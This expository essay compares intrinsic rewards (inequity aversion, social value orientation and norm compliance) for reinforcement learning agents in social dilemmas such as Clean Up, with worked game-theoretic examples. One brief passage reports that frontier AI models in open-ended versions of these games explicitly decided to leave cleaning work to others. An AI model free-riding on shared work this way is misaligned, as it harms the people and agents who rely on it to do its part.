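# Inequity Aversion, Social Value Orientation and Norm Compliance as Rewards for Artificial Agents

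## Two ways to give an artificial agent a social motive

Designers usually give each learning agent one aim, to collect as much reward as it can. When several such agents share an environment, the group often does badly. The agents use up a shared resource, or none of them does a task they all depend on. Researchers have tried to fix this by adding social motives, borrowed from the study of people, to each agent's reward. Two of these motives come from economics and social psychology and concern how payoffs are divided. Inequity aversion is a dislike of earning less than others, or more. Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight someone gives to other people's payoffs relative to their own. A third motive, norm compliance, comes from the study of social norms, the shared standards of approved and disapproved behaviour that groups of people uphold. It depends on whether behaviour fits those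 standards, not on what anybody earns.

A simulated game called Clean Up illustrates the difference. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), five agents share a small grid with an apple field and a river. An agent earns one point for each apple it picks. Waste collects in the river, and the apples grow more slowly as it builds up, then stop growing beyond a certain level. To clear waste, an agent has to leave the apples and go to the river, where it earns nothing. All five need a clean river, but each does best if another agent cleans it.

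Suppose one agent has done some cleaning and picked 2 apples, while the other four have picked 10 each. An agent with no social motive responds only to its own count. An inequity-averse agent also responds to the gap of 8. An agent with a social value orientation gives some weight to what the others have picked. An agent with a norm-compliance motive responds instead to whose turn it was to clean, or to whether the group disapproves of agents that never clean, and it would respond the same way if all five had picked 10.

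### Learning from reward

These agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action was right. Over many episodes (one episode of Clean Up lasts 1,000 steps) it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, towards whatever brings the largest total. In symbols, it maximises the expected value of

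$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count for a little less than near ones.

This is harder when several agents learn at once, for reasons that Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) set out in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each agent's surroundings include the other agents, whose behaviour changes as they learn, so what an agent learns early in training may not hold later. Each agent also sees only the part of the map around it and cannot easily tell whose action brought a reward. For example, an agent that finds the field full of apples has no direct evidence of who cleaned the river.

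Clean Up is a social dilemma, a situation in which each individual gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Hughes and colleagues use a somewhat wider formal definition, which compares the rewards of a cooperator and a defector (an agent that does not cooperate) for every possible number of other agents cooperating. Each agent must earn more when all cooperate than when all defect, and more than it would as the only cooperator. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate (which they call fear), when most others do (greed), or both. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same conditions to a newer suite of nine games. Clean Up is a public goods dilemma, in which an individual gives up some reward to provide something for all. In a commons dilemma, the temptation is to take too much from a shared resource.

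An intrinsic reward is a reward that the designer builds into the agent, in addition to the reward from the environment. The agent maximises the sum of the two, using the same learning method as before. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, connect this with interdependence theory in social psychology, according to which people act on an "effective" version of a game that includes their feelings about what others get. Intrinsic rewards don't change the environment's payoffs, so researchers usually judge a group by its collective return, the sum of those payoffs to all agents over an episode. If intrinsic rewards counted, a designer could make any group look successful by making them large.

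### Rewards that depend on payoffs

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the standard formula for inequity aversion in 1999. For agent $i$ among $N$ agents with payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the version that Hughes and colleagues use amounts to

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

where $B_i$ measures how far the agent is behind its co-players and $A_i$ how far it is ahead of them:

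$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i}(r_j - r_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i}(r_i - r_j)$$

The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second adds up the gaps between the agent and every co-player who has earned more, divides the sum by the total number of co-players, and subtracts the result multiplied by $\alpha_i$. This is disadvantageous inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy. The third term does the same for co-players who have earned less, with the weight $\beta_i$. This is advantageous inequity aversion, which they liken to guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ in most people. Hughes and colleagues note that the evidence for this is mixed, though their own strongest results came from $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. They also had to compare running totals of reward that decay over time, because agents in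 a continuing game pick apples at different moments.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the agent that cleaned the river and picked 2 apples is 8 apples behind each of the other four, so its utility is $2 - 8 = -6$. A picker is 8 ahead of one co-player and level with three. Its average lead is 2, so its utility is $10 - 1 = 9$. Guilt is weak when only one co-player has fallen behind, and it grows as more of them do. Because of envy, the cleaner's utility would rise if the others lost apples, as well as if it picked more itself. This gives an envious agent a reason to punish free riders, even if doing so somewhat reduces its own reward.

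Social value orientation has no term for the gap. In its linear form it is a weighted sum of the agent's own payoff and the average payoff of the others, $\bar r_{-i}$, and an angle $\theta$ fixes the weights:

$$U_i = \cos\theta \cdot r_i + \sin\theta \cdot \bar r_{-i}$$

At 0° only the agent's own payoff counts, at 90° only the others' payoffs count, and at 45° the two count equally. Wei and colleagues use two weights that add up to 1 instead of a cosine and a sine. The best behaviour is the same in both versions if the ratio between the weights is the same, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies.

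At 45° the cleaner's utility is $0.71 \times (2 + 10)$, about 8.5, and a picker's is $0.71 \times (10 + 8)$, about 12.7. The cleaner, which did badly under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, now does rather well because every apple another agent collects adds to its utility. At this angle the agent's own payoff has the same weight as the average of the other four, so each co-player counts for only a quarter as much as the agent itself. An impartial agent, which counts all five equally, would need an angle of about 76°. Guo and colleagues include a scheme called reward exchange that shows the same trade-off. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so with five agents $s = 1/5$ gives everyone the same reward.

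McKee and colleagues turned the angle into a target. They first measure the reward angle, which describes how payoffs currently stand between the agent and the rest:

$$\theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

They then subtract a penalty for the distance between this angle and the one the agent prefers:

$$U_i = r_i - w \cdot \left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(R)\right|$$

Here $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is the target and $w$ sets the weight of the distance relative to the agent's own reward. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, 45° prosocial and 90° altruistic. In the river example, the cleaner's reward angle is $\arctan(10/2)$, or about 79°, and a picker's is $\arctan(8/10)$, or about 39°. If both have a target of 45°, the cleaner is about 34° from the target and the picker about 6°.

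The two forms share a name but can create opposite incentives. Under the linear form, another apple for the others always raises the reward of an agent at 45°. Under the target form, the same apple lowers the reward of a cleaner whose share is already below its target. A 45° target is in effect a preference for equal shares, and McKee and colleagues say that their prosocial agents resemble earlier inequity-averse ones. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the harvest, since five agents with 1 apple each and five with 100 each all stand at 45°. Only the $r_i$ in front gives the agent a reason to prefer the larger harvest.

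Altruism and fairness are therefore separate motives, and Wei and colleagues combine them in one formula. One parameter weights the agent's own payoff against the others', and a second, $\rho$, controls fairness. With equal weights and $\rho = 1$, the cleaner's utility is the average of 2 and 10, which is 6. As $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity, the utility approaches the smaller payoff, 2, and extra apples for agents that are already ahead add nothing.

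### Rewards that depend on conduct

A norm-compliance reward needs a norm to refer to, and a norm differs from a convention. A convention is one of several equally workable ways of coordinating, such as driving on the left in Britain and on the right in North America. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between expecting others to do something and expecting others to think that it should be done. A convention needs only the first expectation, while a social norm also involves the second, and sanctions usually back it. A sanction is an act by which one agent shows disapproval of another, and it normally leaves the recipient worse off. On a road it may be a honk of the horn, and in most of these simulations it is a beam that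 freezes or fines the agent it hits.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, give a norm term in its fullest form. They sum over whole sets of norms, which comes to the same thing as summing over single norms $v$:

$$U_i = r_i - \sum_{v} P_i(v)\, C_i(v)\, v(h)$$

Here $h$ is the record of what the agent has done and in what circumstances, and $v(h)$ is 1 if the agent broke the norm and 0 otherwise. $C_i(v)$ is the cost to the agent of breaking the norm. $P_i(v)$ is the agent's degree of belief that the norm is in force, which for Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan means that the agents in the group comply with it nearly all the time. The formula does not include any other agent's payoff.

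Their norms are short rules that either prohibit or require an action. One rule requires an agent with the role of cleaner to clean the river within the next 20 steps if more than 30% of it is polluted. Suppose an agent loses 5 points for breaking this rule. If it is 90% sure of the rule, it expects to lose 4.5 points by staying among the apples, which is more than it could gain from picking four of them. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the rule holds, it expects to lose half a point, and a single apple makes up for that.

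Researchers describe agents of at least three designs as following norms. In the simplest, the designer writes a rule and sets the penalty the agent receives for breaking it. This is the formula above with $P_i(v)$ fixed at 1, whatever the agent observes. With a belief-weighted penalty, the agent starts with a list of possible rules and adjusts its belief in each by watching what others do. Rather than plan with the full sum, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents either obey every rule whose probability passes a threshold, or draw a set of rules at random according to their beliefs and obey that set for a while.

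Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, reward agents for sanctioning in line with the group. Each agent trains a classifier, a small network that predicts from a scene whether the group would disapprove of the agent in view. An agent that fires its beam when the classifier predicts disapproval receives a bonus. One that fires when the classifier predicts approval receives a penalty, which is twice the bonus in their main experiments. Not firing earns nothing. The intrinsic reward therefore applies only to enforcement, not to compliance. Agents learn to comply because one hit from the beam freezes them for 25 steps, and an agent hit again within 50 steps loses 10 points and is removed for a time.

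An agent under a written rule cleans the river because its designer penalized idleness, while an agent with a belief-weighted penalty cleans because it has concluded that agents in its position do. An agent with the sanctioning reward fires at idlers if the others do, and cleans so that they will not fire at it. Evidence about one of these designs may not apply to another.

### Three test environments

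Much of the evidence comes from three games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes versions of all three in Melting Pot, a suite for testing agents that learn alongside other agents. Its version of Clean Up has seven players instead of the original five. In the original game, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points, whereas in Melting Pot it can fire a beam that removes its target from the game for 50 steps.

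Commons Harvest is a commons dilemma in which players (sixteen in the open version) pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. At each step, an apple regrows with probability 0.025 if three or more apples are nearby, 0.005 if there are two, 0.001 if there is one, and zero if there are none, so a patch stripped bare never recovers. A lone player would have no reason to take the last apple of a patch until the episode was nearly over, but in a group, each player has a reason to take it before someone else does.

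Köster and colleagues' Allelopathic Harvest, a game with 24 players and five colours of berry, adds a coordination problem. Players can replant berries in another colour, and each colour ripens faster the more berries of that colour there are. In Melting Pot's three-colour version, a field of a single colour ripens three times as fast as an evenly divided one. Players disagree about which colour to grow, because each earns 2 points for its favourite and 1 for any other. They would also all rather eat than plant.

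Commons Harvest and Clean Up are standard benchmarks, according to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier models on open-ended versions of both, and no model fully resolved either dilemma. After a successful round of cleaning, some agents explicitly decided to leave the work to others.

### What the agents must observe, and what a designer wants to know

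The formulas differ in what an agent must observe. To compute an inequity penalty or a reward angle, an agent must know what the others have earned, and Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe every other agent's smoothed reward at each step. Vinitsky and colleagues doubt that this will be possible outside a simulation. A company may refuse to publish its agents' rewards because they are proprietary or because it built them from users' private data, and a human being has no reward signal to publish. A self-driving car can hear the driver behind it honk but has no way to measure that driver's satisfaction.

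Norm terms instead require agents to observe behaviour. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents observe everything the others do. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents receive a public record of every sanction and every time an agent could have sanctioned but did not. The games in that work also colour each agent by the work it last did, so idle agents are grey and easy to spot. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier depends on a visible cue of this kind. A fixed written rule requires the least observation, since the agent needs to observe only its own behaviour and the conditions the rule mentions.

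A designer choosing among these rewards wants to know which produce cooperation in a social dilemma and which keep working when a group changes its expectations, since a reward could do well at one and badly at the other. Suppose the five agents at the river have always cleaned in turn, and the group then moves to a single cleaner whom the others compensate with apples. An agent with a written rule about turns will keep following it until somebody rewrites it. An inequity-averse agent or one with a social value orientation has no rule to unlearn, but it can detect the change only through the payoffs. If the compensation leaves everyone's total as it was, the agent's intrinsic reward is also unchanged, and refusing to compensate the cleaner lowers that reward only to the extent that it alters the shares. In theory, the belief-weighted agent is best able to follow the group, provided that the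 new arrangement is among the rules it can consider. The sanctioning agent could follow too, but only while its classifier keeps learning, and Vinitsky and colleagues switched that learning off after a fixed number of steps because cooperation decayed when they left it on.

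## What game theory predicts for each reward

Before training any agents, a designer can learn something about these rewards by reducing a social dilemma to a table of payoffs, adding the intrinsic reward to each entry, and finding the equilibria of the new table. An equilibrium is a combination of behaviours from which no agent gains by departing alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) explain in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that if agents that each maximise their own reward settle into fixed behaviour, that behaviour is an equilibrium. However, a game can have several equilibria, and the table alone does not determine which one the agents will reach.

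The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example of a social dilemma. Two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses the payoffs below in experiments with learning agents. The first number in each cell goes to the agent that chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
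|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, cooperating always takes 1 point from the agent and gives the other agent 2. For an agent with no social motive, defecting is therefore dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other agent does. Two such agents earn 2 points each, but would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

### Inequity aversion leaves two equilibria

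When both agents make the same choice, they earn the same amount, so inequity aversion leaves their utilities at 3 or 2. When their choices differ, their payoffs differ by 3 points, so the defector's utility is $4 - 3\beta$ and the cooperator's is $1 - 3\alpha$.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if neither agent gains by defecting on the other, that is, if $3 \ge 4 - 3\beta$, or $\beta \ge 1/3$. $\alpha$ does not appear because an agent that defects on a cooperator ends up ahead. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, reach the same result from a public goods game. Each player decides how much of their money to contribute, and each unit contributed returns $a$ units to every player. They show that cooperation is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma if $a + \beta > 1$ for both players. Adding one point to every payoff in the example game, which leaves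 the gaps unchanged, makes it match theirs with $a = 2/3$. If only one player meets the condition, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An agent that switches to cooperation while the other defects goes from 2 to $1 - 3\alpha$, so envy only makes the switch worse. What an inequity-averse agent does therefore depends on what it expects. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the other agent cooperating. Its expected utility is

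$$3p + (1-p)(1 - 3\alpha) \ \text{ from cooperating, and } \ p(4 - 3\beta) + 2(1-p) \ \text{ from defecting.}$$

Cooperating is at least as good when

$$p(3\beta - 1) \ge (1-p)(1 + 3\alpha).$$

The left side is what the agent gains, on average, by not exploiting a cooperator, and the right side is what it loses by being the one exploited. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p \ge \frac{1 + 3\alpha}{3\alpha + 3\beta}.$$

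Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives a general version for any Prisoner's Dilemma, which reduces to this formula with the four payoffs above. An agent with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$ cooperates only if it is at least 83% sure that the other will. With $\alpha = 4$ and the same $\beta$, it must be at least 94% sure. Fehr and Schmidt use all three values to describe the preferences of experimental subjects.

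They also assume that $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$ and stays below 1, since at $\beta = 1$ a person would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead over someone else. Within those limits, the required belief in the partner is always above two thirds in this game, even for a strongly inequity-averse agent.

This formula predicts defection at $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the setting that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. With so little guilt, an agent gets a utility of 3.85 from exploiting a cooperator, so it defects whatever it expects the other to do. But their game also allowed agents to fine each other, and Fehr and Schmidt show that the option to punish reverses the effect of envy. Suppose that, after both have chosen, an agent can give up $c$ points to take 1 point from the other. An exploited cooperator that does this loses $c$ but closes the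 gap by $1 - c$, so its utility rises if $\alpha(1 - c) > c$. If $c = 0.5$, any $\alpha$ above 1 is enough. The cooperator keeps punishing until the two are level. In the example, it gives up 3 points to take 6, and both finish at −2. An agent that foresees this does better to cooperate and earn 3.

Fehr and Schmidt show that one player envious enough to punish defectors can enforce cooperation among players who care only about money, provided that its own guilt weight $\beta$ is high enough for it to cooperate without a threat. Two envious agents can also deter each other without either needing much guilt. Envy makes cooperation harder when agents cannot punish and easier when they can, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium in both cases. Fehr and Schmidt argue that people would nevertheless choose full cooperation, because it stands out as the only outcome that is both equal and efficient.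 That argument is weaker for agents that start with random behaviour and learn from reward, since they do not compare the possible outcomes and pick the one that stands out.

Having the agents move in sequence can also solve the problem of belief. If the second agent sees the first agent's choice and has $\beta$ above 1/3, it answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Even a purely selfish first mover then cooperates, because it earns 3 instead of 2. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. Fehr and Schmidt show that nobody contributes if more than $a(n-1)/2$ players would always free-ride. In a group of four with $a = 0.4$ this limit is 0.6, so one free rider is enough to stop three inequity-averse players from contributing.

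### Social value orientation and the size of the weight

Linear SVO has a simpler effect. Cooperating costs the agent 1 point and gives the other 2, so an agent with angle $\theta$ cooperates when $2\sin\theta \ge \cos\theta$, or

$$\tan\theta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \theta \ge 26.6^\circ.$$

The condition is the same whether the other agent cooperates or defects, so above 26.6° cooperation is dominant and the agent's expectations about its partner don't matter. However, the agent will keep cooperating even with a partner that always defects, earning 1 point a round while its partner earns 4.

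*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) reaches the same threshold by another route. It defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest share of the group's total payoff that, when added to each player's own payoff, makes some socially best outcome an equilibrium. In the example, an agent facing a cooperator gets $3 + 6s$ from cooperating and $4 + 5s$ from defecting, so the level is 1. At that level, the agent gives its own payoff a weight of 2 and the other's a weight of 1, which corresponds to an SVO angle with a tangent of 1/2. The paper also mentions the stricter question of how large the share must be for every equilibrium to be socially best. For linear SVO in this game, any angle above 26.6° meets this stricter test too. Inequity aversion never meets it, because mutual defection is always an equilibrium.

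Cooperation is independent of belief here partly because defecting gains 1 point whether the other agent cooperates or defects. Hashidate gives an example where the gain depends on what the other agent does. Both agents earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and the agent it exploits loses 2. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so a weight of 1/3 on the other's payoff is enough. Cooperating with a defector lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 2, so the weight must be 1. Agents with weights between these values cooperate if they expect cooperation and defect if they expect defection. Hashidate shows that if players' weights are spread evenly over this range, and everyone knows the spread but not the other player's weight, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria.

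Adding a concern for fairness can also make an agent's best choice depend again on what it expects the other to do. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines an agent's utility as $\log r_i$ plus a weight times $\log r_j$, so the same increase in payoff counts for more when an agent has little. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a weight of $\log(4/3)/\log 3$, about 0.26. Cooperating with a defector halves the agent's own payoff and doubles the other's, so it is worthwhile only if the weight is at least 1. Between 0.26 and 1, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria.

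In larger groups, whether agents with a linear SVO reward contribute depends on how much each contribution returns. Contributing one unit in Fehr and Schmidt's public goods game lowers the contributor's payoff by $1 - a$ and raises the average payoff of the others by $a$, so an agent contributes only if the tangent of its SVO angle is at least $(1-a)/a$. When $a = 0.4$, this threshold is 1.5, an angle of about 56°, so agents at 45° would all free-ride.

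McKee and colleagues' version instead penalises distance from a target angle. With a target of 45°, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both on target, since equal payoffs give an angle of 45° whatever their size. An exploiter's angle is $\arctan(1/4)$, about 14°, and an exploited cooperator's is about 76°, so each is 31° away from the target. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is one if the penalty for a distance of 31° is at least 1 point. With this target, the reward is in effect inequity aversion with equal weights on envy and guilt.

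A higher target changes the result. When an agent with a target of 90° faces a defector, its angle is 45° if it defects and 76° if it cooperates, so the penalty favours cooperating. This starts at a target of about 60°, and cooperation is dominant once the penalty per degree is large enough. However, an agent can also move its angle towards 90° by earning less itself, even if nobody else earns more, and only the agent's own payoff in the formula discourages that.

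### A cost for breaking a norm

Suppose a norm requires cooperation and an agent loses $k$ points whenever it defects. Defecting earns 1 extra point whatever the other agent does, so cooperation is dominant for any $k$ above 1. This calculation doesn't use the other agent's payoff. Like an agent with a high SVO, this one cooperates with everybody, including partners that exploit it.

Now suppose the cost of defecting depends on how widely the agent thinks others share the norm. If it expects a share $q$ of the group to approve of cooperation and disapprove of defection, its expected cost is $kq$, and it cooperates only when $kq \ge 1$. It must therefore expect at least half the group to share the norm when $k = 2$, and at least a fifth when $k = 5$. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula has the same structure, but uses the probability that the norm is in force instead of the share of approvers.

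If the agent judges approval by what others do, $q$ equals the probability $p$ that its partner cooperates. Cooperation then requires $p \ge 1/k$, and there are again two equilibria, one where everybody believes in the norm and follows it, and one where nobody cooperates and defecting carries no penalty. Inequity aversion also produces two equilibria, but within Fehr and Schmidt's limits the belief required for cooperation cannot fall below two thirds. With the belief-weighted norm, a designer can lower the required belief as far as desired by raising $k$.

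Some norms apply only in certain circumstances. Tennant and colleagues penalize one type of agent by 5 only when it defects on a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and this penalty replaces the game's payoffs. If a designer instead added the penalty to the payoffs, an agent that looked only one round ahead would copy its partner's previous move. Two such agents would keep cooperating if both cooperated in the first round, and keep defecting if both defected. If only one of them cooperated in the first round, they would take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round.

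The prediction changes if a norm applies to outcomes instead of actions. *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2021) models a person who trades off their own payoff against the social appropriateness of the outcome. To calculate how appropriate an outcome is, the model adds up how much more each player would have earned in every other outcome. This total measures dissatisfaction, and the outcome with the smallest total is the norm. In the example game, the total is 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for each of the other three outcomes, so mutual cooperation is the norm and the others are equally inappropriate.

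An agent that gives enough weight to appropriateness won't defect on a cooperator. But if the other agent defects, both choices lead to outcomes with the lowest appropriateness rating, so the agent defects too. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, as it does under inequity aversion. To make cooperation dominant, a norm has to condemn defecting regardless of the outcome.

### The Stag Hunt and the problem of trust

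In some dilemmas, agents have no incentive to exploit a cooperator, but they may still defect for fear of cooperating alone. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can forage alone. Tennant and colleagues' version has the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma above, except that mutual cooperation pays 5 each. Hunting is the best reply to a hunter (5 against 4), and foraging is the best reply to a forager (2 against 1). Mutual hunting and mutual foraging are therefore both equilibria even without a social motive, and an agent should hunt if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

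Under inequity aversion the required belief becomes

$$p \ge \frac{1 + 3\alpha}{2 + 3\alpha + 3\beta}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ raises this threshold, because an envious agent suffers more from hunting alone while its partner earns 4. Raising $\beta$ lowers it. When the two weights are equal, the threshold is 50%, the same as with no social motive. Within Fehr and Schmidt's limits, inequity aversion therefore never makes this Stag Hunt easier and usually makes it harder.

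Linear SVO lowers the threshold, and at angles above 26.6° hunting is dominant. For several settings of each reward, the table gives the lowest probability of the other agent cooperating at which an agent will also cooperate. For the weighted norm cost, the values are calculated assuming that the agent expects as many others to approve of cooperation as to practise it.

| Reward | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
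|---|---|---|
| No social motive | never cooperates | 50% |
| Inequity aversion, α = 0, β = 0.6 | 56% | 26% |
| Inequity aversion, α = 1, β = 0.6 | 83% | 59% |
| Inequity aversion, α = 4, β = 0.6 | 94% | 82% |
| Inequity aversion, α = 5, β = 0.05 | never cooperates | 93% |
| Linear SVO, 15° | never cooperates | 18% |
| Linear SVO, 30° | always cooperates | always cooperates |
| 45° target, penalty of 2 for a 31° distance | 75% | 50% |
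| Fixed norm cost of 2 | always cooperates | always cooperates |
| Norm cost of 2 × expected approval | 50% | 25% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer model learning agents that each start with a belief about how likely their partner is to hunt, choose their best reply, and update the belief after seeing what the partner does. If both beliefs start above the threshold, both agents hunt, the beliefs rise and the agents keep hunting. If both start below it, both agents end up foraging. The range of starting beliefs that leads to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin of joint hunting grows as either agent becomes more prosocial, meaning that it gives more weight to its partner's payoff. They also prove that one prosocial agent is enough to make joint hunting the only stable result if it gives that payoff enough weight.

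In the example, that point comes when the agent gives its partner's payoff a third of the total weight, an angle of 26.6°. The prosocial agent then hunts regardless of what its partner does. A selfish partner that observes this raises its belief that the agent will hunt above 50% and starts hunting too, because it now earns 5 by hunting and 4 by foraging. The prosocial agent also earns 5, more than the 2 it would have earned if both had foraged. So a designer who controls only one agent and cares only about its payoff may still have a reason to make it prosocial.

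The argument depends on the partner's incentives. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner that expects cooperation still prefers to defect, so it may exploit the prosocial agent, as Peysakhovich and Lerer note. They add that acting selfishly is better if the partner cannot learn to hunt. In their simulations of a simple two-agent Stag Hunt, making one agent prosocial was almost as effective as making both prosocial, although even two prosocial agents did not guarantee success.

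Results were more mixed beyond this simple case. When five agents occupied a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five would hunt. When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a "weak-link" game, where the group's success depends on whoever makes the least effort, coordination stayed poor even with five prosocial agents, partly because an agent that raises its effort above the group's minimum lowers its own payoff and benefits nobody until the others follow.

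Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried games on a small grid, where agents had to learn sequences of moves. Making one agent prosocial helped when the task was to let plants ripen before picking them, because agents that moved at random often came across ripe plants and learned their value. It helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag moved towards the nearest agent. That agent usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

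### Choosing between conventions

The Stag Hunt has a better equilibrium and a worse one, and a concern for others can push agents towards the better one. In a convention such as which side of the road to drive on, the equilibria are equally good. Suppose that two drivers each earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they choose different sides. Their payoffs are equal in every outcome, so the inequity penalty is always zero and no value of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ affects their choices.

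Linear SVO does not help either, because it multiplies every payoff by $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, which leaves their order unchanged. The 45° target treats left and right alike, and when both drivers earn 0, computing the reward angle requires dividing zero by zero, so a designer would have to set it by hand. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's calculation also rates the two sides equally. Any reward computed only from payoffs has this limitation here, because the payoffs do not favour either side.

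A norm-compliance reward can favor one side of the road. If an agent loses $k$ points for driving on the right, it drives on the left when $p \ge (1 - k)/2$, where $p$ is now the chance that the other driver is on the left. At $k = 0.5$, a 25% chance is enough. Above $k = 1$, the agent always drives on the left, even in a country where everybody drives on the right. A written rule may therefore lead the agent to choose the wrong side, a risk that can be reduced by making the penalty depend on what the agent believes the local norm is.

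Inequity aversion can do harm when agents disagree about which convention is best. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both earn 0. Without a social motive, each agent would rather accept the other's favourite and earn 1 than fail to coordinate and earn 0. With inequity aversion, the worse-off agent's utility is $1 - \alpha$, which is negative when $\alpha$ is above 1, so that agent would rather fail to coordinate.

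An agent with $\alpha > 1$ whose favourite is A does best to choose A whatever the other agent does. If the other chooses A, choosing A gives it $2 - \beta$ and choosing B gives it 0. If the other chooses B, choosing A gives it 0 and choosing B gives it a negative utility. Two such agents with different favourites therefore always fail to coordinate and earn nothing, although both would have earned more under either convention.

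Linear SVO avoids this result but does not determine which convention the agents adopt. At 45° the two conventions have equal utility for both agents. Above 45° each agent prefers the convention that gives the other the higher payoff, so they disagree again.

*Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (2010) studies similar conflicts between whole populations. It finds that when two populations with incompatible preferences play only against each other, no threshold separates a solution that is better for everyone from a safer one, unlike in the ordinary Stag Hunt. Köster and colleagues' berry game contains a larger version of the same conflict.

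### Shared expectations

When payoffs don't determine which convention agents adopt, their expectations of each other can. The philosopher David Lewis developed this account in *Convention* (1969). In the driving game, an agent does best to drive on the left if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. The first drivers may have chosen the left by accident, but once most drivers use it, each new driver expects this to continue, drives on the left, and gives everyone else more reason to expect it. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it if others do, where all of this is common knowledge.

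In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri extends this to social dilemmas. She argues that people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it and to approve of following it. The calculation with $kq$ is a simple version of this idea. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no selfish reason to cooperate even if its partner will, but if defecting also loses it $k$ points per unit of expected approval, its best choice depends on its expectations. The norm turns the dilemma into a coordination game in which cooperation is one of the possible conventions.

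In *The Bounds of Reason* (2009), the economist Herbert Gintis compares a norm to a choreographer who tells each player which part to play. The result is a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. For example, the agents that disagree about A and B could toss a coin and follow it, and each would earn 1.5 on average. Without a signal, they might choose differently and earn nothing.

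Here too the outcome depends on the period over which an inequity term compares payoffs. If it compares them round by round, an agent with $\alpha$ above 1 will refuse to follow the coin whenever it favours the other agent. If it compares totals over many rounds, the totals roughly even out, and the agent has little reason to refuse.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build this idea into their agents. They call an agent's beliefs about norms a "correlating device", because agents that believe in the same norms, including newcomers that have learned them, can predict each other's behaviour and adjust their own accordingly. When agents agree closely enough about which norms are in force, a designer can guarantee that those norms remain stable by penalising violations heavily enough.

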